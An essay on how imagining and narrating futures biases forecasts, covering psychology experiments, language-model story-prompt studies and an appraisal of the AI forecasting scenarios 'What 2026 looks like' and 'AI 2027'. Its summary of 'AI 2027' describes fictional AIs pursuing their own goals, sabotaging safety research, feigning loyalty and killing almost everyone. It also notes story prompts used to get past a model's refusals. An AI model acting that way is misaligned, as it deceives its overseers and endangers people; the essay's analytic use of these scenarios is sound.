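Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in a 1983 paper. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers replaced the description with only Linda's age, 31, and the fact that she was a woman, almost everyone got it right.

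In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but it more than tripled the figure. The forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to that same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

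Tversky and Kahneman thought that people given a cause and an effect were partly judging how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and forgetting that the cause might not occur. An invasion of Poland, for example, would have been a good reason to break off relations.

One defence of these forecasters is that each saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. Those who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have considered, so they could reasonably have given a higher probability. On this view, the group that read the shorter version made the mistake by failing to imagine that route, and a story about Poland would have improved its forecasts.

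This can't explain the fallacy in general, since people also commit it when they see both options side by side and have money at stake. In another of the 1983 experiments, students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. But the shorter sequence is the longer one without its first green, so it turns up whenever the longer one does.

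People make fewer errors about combined events when a question asks for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger, but 65% of respondents gave it the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by using frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. That seems too strong, because frequencies did not eliminate the fallacy when Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated an earlier set of Linda experiments with about 1,000 people in 2021. Still, a forecaster can easily ask in how many of 100 possible futures AGI arrives by 2035, and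 in how many it arrives by 2035 from a Chinese company.

Errors of this kind grow with the length of a story. Suppose a scenario about AGI has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8⁸ = 0.17, or 17%.

A story with eight steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has only a 43% chance of happening in full. Yudkowsky asks readers of his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. A low probability doesn't discredit a story, though, because every sufficiently detailed future is improbable, including the one that will happen.

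Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the reverse error. An outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways may be quite probable, but it makes a poor story. If there were eight independent routes to AGI by some date, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A reader with one vivid story in mind may therefore overrate its route and underrate the overall chance of AGI by that date.

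### Imagining one outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

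A year earlier, Lee Ross and colleagues had found a similar effect when people explained an event. They gave participants case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it more likely after explaining it.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining could also change what people did. In their early experiments, people who pictured themselves being arrested or winning a contest thought it more likely to happen to them. The researchers then visited homes in Arizona, where they told some residents about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who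 were only told about them.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who also tried to imagine having them thought they were more likely to catch the disease if the symptoms were familiar, and less likely if they were vague.

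*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect on mock jurors who read about a murder in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. The defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match too.

How easily people can imagine an outcome of AGI is a poor guide to how likely it is. A robot army is much easier to picture than a society that gradually hands its decisions to software through thousands of small purchases that each make sense. Someone who tries and fails to picture such a society may conclude that it won't happen.

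Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation than availability in his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and judge how well it fits what they know. This makes them more likely to notice supporting evidence and overlook other possibilities. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. If so, novelists should be especially prone to the effect, since they may spend years treating one future as true.

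The basic finding has held up in many studies, although most of them used different events as well as different participants. In a later paper on explanation, Tešić and Hahn write that research has "consistently shown" that an explanation increases confidence. In 2013 Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter had people imagine social events in their own future, some of them several times. Repetition made emotional events, but not neutral ones, seem more plausible. The classic experiments date from before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance, so the published results may exaggerate the effect. Carroll's election study seems never to have been replicated in a large preregistered study.

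### Explaining an event as if it had happened

Novelists often write about the future in the past tense, and some planners deliberately do the same. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this practice by asking people to explain events. They independently varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether people were to treat it as certain.

People who treated the event as certain gave more reasons for it, and more of their reasons described specific actions somebody might have taken. Moving the event from the future to the past had little effect by itself.

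The study is now best known through the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. He wrote that the 1989 research found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But Mitchell and colleagues counted and classified the reasons people gave, without testing whether those reasons were correct.

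Premortems may still be useful against overconfidence. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. The researchers again measured confidence, not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students' judgements became more accurate.

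A forecaster could use the same exercise to look for routes to AGI. She would suppose that it is 2035 and that AGI has come from a small network trained on very little text, then explain how this happened. The 1989 results suggest that she would think of more routes, and more concrete ones, than if she asked whether this could happen. Koehler's review suggests that she would also come to think this outcome more likely, so she should write down her probability for it before she starts.

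### Experts imagine the end of Canada

If imagining one outcome makes it seem too likely, imagining several might reduce that bias. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found some support for this in 1995. People who explained one outcome and then a plausible alternative showed less bias than people who explained only the first. Scenario consultants sell businesses a more elaborate version of this exercise, in which executives write full stories about several futures, partly to reduce their overconfidence in any one.

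Philip Tetlock tried the consultants' method on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the book covers an almost 20-year project in which experts estimated the chances of political and economic events, usually by assigning probabilities to three possible outcomes. As Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. "Foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt grand theories, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes were also much more willing to change their minds, moving about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required when events surprised them, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

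In a scenario exercise, Tetlock had experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It, first published by Econlib in 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the experts rated almost every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

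Tetlock thought that specific images crowded out other possibilities. An expert starts with the general idea that Canada might break up, then pictures Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario, and Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States. These stories are plausible, and they make it hard to keep in mind all the ways in which nothing much happens.

The experts' forecasts also became less accurate, because they had assigned higher probabilities to events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors. They knew enough to fill in the details of a strange scenario and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. Hedgehogs avoided this mistake because they dismissed the scenarios.

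An invented example shows how much this can worsen a forecast. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. If the country stays together, her Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Now suppose that after the exercise she still gives 80% to staying together but gives 78% to breaking up, for a total of 158%. If she shrinks both numbers in proportion so that they add up to 100%, they become about 51% and 49%, and her score is 0.49, almost the same as the 0.50 she would get by giving each outcome 50%.

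Checking that probabilities add up is therefore useful but not enough. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) notes that people whose probabilities break the rules can't be reliably well calibrated, but those who follow the rules may still be wrong. In earlier studies by Wright and colleagues, people with more consistent probabilities were not better calibrated. But Wright, Bolger and Rowe add that for events in the far future, consistency is all anyone can check. People who run workshops on AGI scenarios could do this in a few minutes by asking for probabilities before and after and adding up each set.

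Tetlock's exercise covered only two topics, and an exercise that makes change seem more likely will hurt forecasts wherever little changes. The outcome in Canada was also close, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in October 1995 by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. If they had approved it, the foxes' inflated estimates might have looked wise. The exercise might even have improved forecasts of AI since 2022, because most forecasters expected too little progress. But the improvement would have come from a bias that happened to match events, and forecasters could not have known beforehand that it would.

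### A randomised trial

Tetlock later helped run a trial in which imagining scenarios did better. From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in forecasting world politics. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes their team's experiments in the tournament. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

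The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also varied whether people worked alone, alone but with sight of the crowd's answers, or in a team.

The table gives the average first-year Brier scores (lower is better), grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

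| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's answers | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's answers | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's answers | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
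| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, people with scenario training did better than people with no training, and people with probability training did better than both, after the researchers adjusted for people choosing which questions to answer. The gap between the two kinds of training was small. If they had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about one time in forty.

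Scenario training helped mainly in the first week. By the middle weeks, people with the training scored almost the same as people without it, and in the last week the scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Perhaps thinking of alternatives helps most when a question is new and there is little news about it. But the figures in the table aren't adjusted for which questions people chose, so such small differences may not be meaningful.

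Several differences between the two studies could explain why imagining scenarios hurt judgement in one and helped it in the other. The scenario course warned people not to predict too much change, construct incoherent scenarios, or give a set of competing outcomes more than 100% in total, all errors that Tetlock's experts had made. Most of the questions had only two outcomes, and forecasters gave a single probability that the event would happen, which made totals like 158% unlikely. Tetlock's experts also gave their new estimates just after imagining particular futures for Canada or Japan, whereas the volunteers learned a general technique and then applied it, or didn't, over several months.

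The trial can't show which of these differences mattered, because Mellers and colleagues tested the course as a whole. They also tested it for only one year. In the second year they kept the most effective methods, which included probability training but not scenario training.

Some events surprised all the forecasters. In September 2011 they were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Such clashes had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, and the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

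The results may not carry over to AGI. Questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418. The forecasters answered dozens of them and could see their scores, so they had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2040 gets no such feedback. She can still follow the more successful course's first piece of advice, to start from how often similar things have happened, but people disagree about what AGI is similar to.

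### Asking language models for stories

Researchers have also tested whether telling a story improves language models' forecasts. For *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023 about events of 2022, which fell after the September 2021 training cutoff OpenAI gave for both models. They either asked directly who was likely to win an Academy Award or asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. They put each request to each model 100 times.

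| Award in 2022 | GPT-4 named the winner when asked directly | GPT-4 named the winner in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Economic forecasts gave mixed results. GPT-4 refused to predict inflation or unemployment when asked directly, but it gave figures when asked to write a speech by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. The range of its answers included the true unemployment rate in every month. Its inflation figures were closer to what consumers had expected than to actual inflation. Forecasts from an unnamed economics professor in a similar story were poor. The fictional Powell's forecasts got worse when Pham and Cunningham added the fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine.

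Much of the improvement on the awards came from getting the model to answer at all. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined almost half the time and named several people 26% of the time. It gave a single name in about 26 of 100 attempts, and 19 of those were right. That is 73%, which is much closer to 97% than the figure in the table. Pham and Cunningham acknowledge that OpenAI's restrictions may explain the difference, but also speculate that storytelling itself makes the model predict better.

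The 100 attempts per award also count as only one forecast each, because the model answered the same question every time. Leaked information could also explain the correct predictions. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the training data included a small amount of material from after the cutoff. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office takings, which the models got wrong. But a model could have picked up the name of a famous Oscar winner without picking up a lottery number.

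*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that language models would treat a story about the future as a forecast. In the informal tests it reports, GPT-3.5 was asked for a text from the future and seemed to write from the standpoint of somebody living today. The paper tentatively suggests that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, the model probably picked up novelists' preference for exciting outcomes along with their style.

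Later tests have mostly produced evidence against storytelling. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lu asked each question directly and also asked for a script in which Tetlock and the election forecaster Nate Silver discuss the answer on the day it became known. The models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two men lamented a mistaken forecast, so the prompt had to say that they were never wrong.

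Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script. Lu's Brier scores count only one outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 went from 0.135 to 0.199, and Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet from 0.181 to 0.235. Only the Chinese model Qwen3-235B improved, slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. On a separate set of 130 questions, ten of the 12 did worse. These models were generally willing to answer directly, so a story was no longer needed to get around refusals.

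Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four language models with 100 forecasting questions. Several of the prompts came from research on human judgement. In one, a premortem, the model had to suppose that the event had definitely happened, or definitely hadn't, and explain how. This improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, which was too little to distinguish from chance after correction for the number of prompts. A prompt to imagine different scenarios did about the same, and combining the two did no better.

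Prompts that asked a model how often similar events had happened did slightly better, though only in the simpler of two statistical analyses. The human volunteers trained in probability had also forecast better than those given scenario training. But advice that helps people can harm a model's forecasts, as when a prompt to reason with Bayes' rule made them clearly worse.

All of these models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may respond differently to a story. Researchers have also begun to use models to generate possible outcomes, the part of forecasting where imagination is more likely to help. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) has a model propose ten hypotheses for a question with no list of answers, and counts it as successful if any of them matches what happened. If each hypothesis had an independent 10% chance of being right,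 the model would succeed on about 65% of the questions, without having to identify which hypothesis was right.

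## How well have AI forecasts written as stories done?

Some AI forecasters have spent months writing detailed stories about the next few years, with dates, and have invited readers to check them, whereas most people in those experiments spent a few minutes imagining a future that a researcher had chosen for them. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the two best-known stories, the second with a team. Both were roughly right about how AI would improve. The first was much less accurate about how society would respond. The second depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, so nobody can check its main claim yet.

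### A history of the future, written in 2021

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* (2021) while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He wrote a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026 in order, assuming each time that everything in the earlier chapters had happened. He wanted to avoid deciding on an ending and arranging the plot to reach it, as novelists often do. At several points he found the plot implausible but couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, and challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021.

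He posted his story more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022 and spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the largest ones in 2023. The United States and China fight over chips in 2024. By 2025 it is fashionable to let models run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the story's first three chapters on the same scale that Arb had used for the science fiction writers.

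| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Leaving out the unclear cases, 73% of Kokotajlo's claims were right, compared with 44% for Asimov and 47% for Clarke. But Asimov and Clarke were predicting at least 30 years ahead and Kokotajlo only one to three, and his accuracy fell from year to year even within that span. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on the second story.

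Another grader might have reached a different total. Spicer was especially impressed by the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), counts it as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year.

Kokotajlo's best predictions were about what engineers would do next. His "notes to self" are now called chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. His "bureaucracies", in which one copy of a model gives work to another and a third reviews it, resemble the software that now runs AI agents. He told Asterisk that he just asked what the obvious next step would be once companies had models that predicted text well, and that he was lucky to get the years right. He predicted the size and cost of models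 by extending trends that another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, had already studied.

He was wrong about how companies would build agents. He expected them to train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. In his story, AI assistants in 2026 also play video games with their users. He now thinks a little arithmetic would have shown him that processing the images costs too much for the revenue it would bring in.

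Kokotajlo's largest errors are about society. In the story, political campaigns and governments use AI to produce ever better propaganda, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories with different permitted opinions. The Mormons run a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email program and social network. Little of this happened, and Kokotajlo concedes he was probably wrong, though he points out that people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but companies finished them late and the shortage got worse.

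With 2026 nearly over, the last chapter's central claim, that AI assistants would do valuable work, has come true. Kokotajlo predicted that world economic growth would not accelerate, which looks right. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, which was too low. He also underestimated what AI could do. In his story's 2025, AI hardly ever has a useful research idea, but real models have since solved open problems in mathematics and physics.

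Spicer also had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones. This is the reverse of the pattern among the novelists, who were often better at guessing what machine intelligence would lead to than how it would arise. Kokotajlo followed AI research closely, so his record fits the view that technical knowledge helps with questions about machines.

His published story stops just before the claims that most readers would have found hardest to accept. He explained in a later note that his median date for AGI had been about 2029, and that AI took over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He found the takeover confusing to write about and posted the earlier years first. Readers who thought AGI was decades away told him the story seemed about right, without noticing where it was heading. The story scored well for its predictions about chatbots and chips, but that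 score does not cover the takeover.

Here too, Kokotajlo's success may partly reflect hindsight selection, since people chose which story to remember. He wrote his for a workshop that encouraged others to write their own, and people posted similar scenarios in 2022 and 2023, but the other stories have received far less scrutiny.

### Superhuman AI by the end of 2027

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are especially good at AI research. In early 2026 the agents help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without them. In early 2027 they come close to automating the company's programming, and China steals a copy of them, which narrows OpenBrain's lead.

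AI then takes over the rest of the company's research. Each generation builds a better successor in less time, until by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, with an account of how the first machine came about, which novelists had mostly left out.

The AIs also develop goals of their own. Staff find signs that one is sabotaging research on AI safety, and somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. People hand over more and more decisions to AIs that only seem loyal, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few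 months to develop a safer design, which works.

The AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes how the team divided the work. Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo supplied much of the overall plot, Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, spent much less time on the project but rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The team credits him with "the fun parts of the story". The team also ran about 25 role-play exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

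The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, then threw the result away and started again. It wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the second ending to show what success might look like and to keep readers from thinking the team was certain of disaster.

The writers sometimes chose events that weren't the most likely at that step. Lifland points out that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, even though each one will probably be wrong. For example, the team had to give its AIs specific goals, and Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the goals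 it chose were right.

### Where the date came from

The team published a numerical model along with the story. The model starts from METR's time horizon, a measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. One part projects how fast the horizon will grow, and another estimates how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. A separate calculation estimates the time from that point to superintelligence.

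In the first version, Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to slower growth. The choice greatly affects the forecast. If AI can do one-hour tasks today and replacing programmers requires 2,048-hour tasks, about a working year, then AI is 11 doublings away. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the last, the total is 6(1 − *r*¹¹)/(1 − *r*) months, or 66 months if *r* is 1.

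| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach a working year | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 66 months | Never |
| 1% shorter | 63 months | 50 years |
| 10% shorter | 41 months | 5 years |

Lifland justifies an infinite horizon by arguing that if AI becomes better than the best people at every task, there will be no task length at which it starts failing more than half the time. He also thinks that someone who can finish a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. He set the rate of speed-up largely by judging how hard such steps seemed, and gave a little weight to past data.

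The physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this part of the model in 2025. With a curve like the one in the bottom row, the date when the horizon becomes infinite hardly depends on what AI can do now. A forecaster who starts from one-minute tasks and assumes the same six months for the next doubling also reaches an infinite horizon in five years. The team had also shared a graph that didn't match its model, and it later acknowledged the error.

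In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the team largely accepted that the method was weak, admitting "huge weaknesses" that included doubt about whether any finite horizon means AI can replace programmers. The team had already built a new model, and now added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The new model was still sensitive to the disputed number. When one reader switched off the shrinking doubling times in the December 2025 version, the predicted date for fully automated coding moved to 2042.

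A more basic weakness is that the story's date didn't come from the timeline model. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, partly because he thought AI mainly lacked practice at long tasks and companies had barely started training it on them. By the time the team built the model, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so they left it. Lifland describes the model as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. If AI becomes superhuman in 2027, that will be better evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement than for the model's published curves.

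### One page in eight claims

Readers can check much of *AI 2027* against events, but they first have to turn the story into testable claims. This takes a lot of work for the chapter on late 2026, for example.

| Claim in the chapter | What kind of claim it is | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain releases a model that costs a tenth as much as its last one | Scorable after a choice | Decide which real company and models to compare |
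| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Scorable | Choose an index and read it on December 31 |
| OpenBrain is among the companies leading the rise | Depends on the previous claim | First check that investors can buy its shares |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others | Nearly empty | Almost any outcome fits |
| The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Scorable with a threshold | For example, job advertisements fall by a third in a year |
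| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Scorable | Count the crowd |
| The Defense Department begins to hire OpenBrain | Scorable after a choice | If OpenBrain is OpenAI, this happened in June 2025, more than a year early |
| People ask whether AI is bigger than fire | Colour | None |

Only the predictions about the stock market's rise and the protest are nearly specific enough to score. The third claim also implies that the leading AI company will have gone public. A grader could make the claim about "turmoil" true or false by choosing the threshold after seeing the employment figures.

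The claims also depend on one another. Programmers who lose their jobs are more likely to join a protest, so a grader who awards one point for predicting the job losses and another for predicting the protest may be rewarding one good guess twice. All the claims depend on AI agents becoming useful, which was the team's main prediction. Counting successes can therefore overstate the evidence that the team forecasts well.

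The team put numbers beside the text, which made its forecasts easier to grade because nobody had to interpret the plot. It expected the leading company to reach annual revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed a combined annual revenue of $100 billion in July, so at least one of them was already above $50 billion. The revenue forecast has therefore done well.

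### The authors mark their own work

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, the individual results varied a lot:

- The team had expected AI to reach 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, so AI made 2.5 of the expected 13 points.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its value reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
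- METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph.
- The race between American companies was closer than in the story. OpenBrain leads by three to nine months, while the real leader was at most two months ahead.

The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Critics argued that even 65% was too generous. The authors themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research, on which the whole plot depends, was only 17% of what they had predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

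Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing of influential AI forecasting models. So far, the most detailed grading of *AI 2027* is by its own authors, though they did publish unfavourable results and their spreadsheet.

### Later, then earlier

The forecasters have changed their dates by more than the gap between the story and real events would suggest. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, with Lifland's at about 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander described the scenario as fast, at about the 80th percentile of speed.

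The first big revision came with the new model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The table shows what followed. The milestones differ, so only the direction of each change can be compared.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI can do all of a company's programming | Three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027* |
| February 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
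| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives it a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that the team had promised to update in both directions. That is a better sign than the surveys' dates, which kept moving the same way. But even a careful team doesn't know the date very precisely if it moves its forecast back by years and forward again within a year.

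The November change came mainly from a METR study of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many tests into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year after. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the extra speed.

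*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes to AI 80% of the 0.9 increase in speed over a baseline of 1. That is an increase of 0.72, so it estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team had spent a year backing away from its story and correcting its method. This moved its forecast in the wrong direction, since the story was closer to METR's figure than the more careful model that replaced it.

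Several people think the team has now revised its forecast too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, confirmed most of METR's findings but doubts the conclusions the forecasters drew from them. Anthropic's faster progress may be largely due to more computing power for experiments. That progress is also only in AI research, and an excellent AI researcher might still be held up by a lack of data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that question.

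Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He strongly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately revised his view of whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the study as confirming an already obvious trend, though he notes the wide uncertainty. In the public version, METR removed the evidence for its view that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the speed-up, so outsiders can't check that step.

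Not all novelists find the plot convincing either. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who correctly predicted the fall in the price of solar power, published a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), about six weeks before the update.

### One path among many

A vivid story can make the future it describes seem too likely, as Tetlock found when his experts imagined the end of Canada. *AI 2027* is prone to this effect because its title includes a year and it follows one company in great detail. Many readers took it as a claim that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to its website saying it didn't know when AGI would arrive, which suggests that earlier warnings hadn't prevented this misreading.

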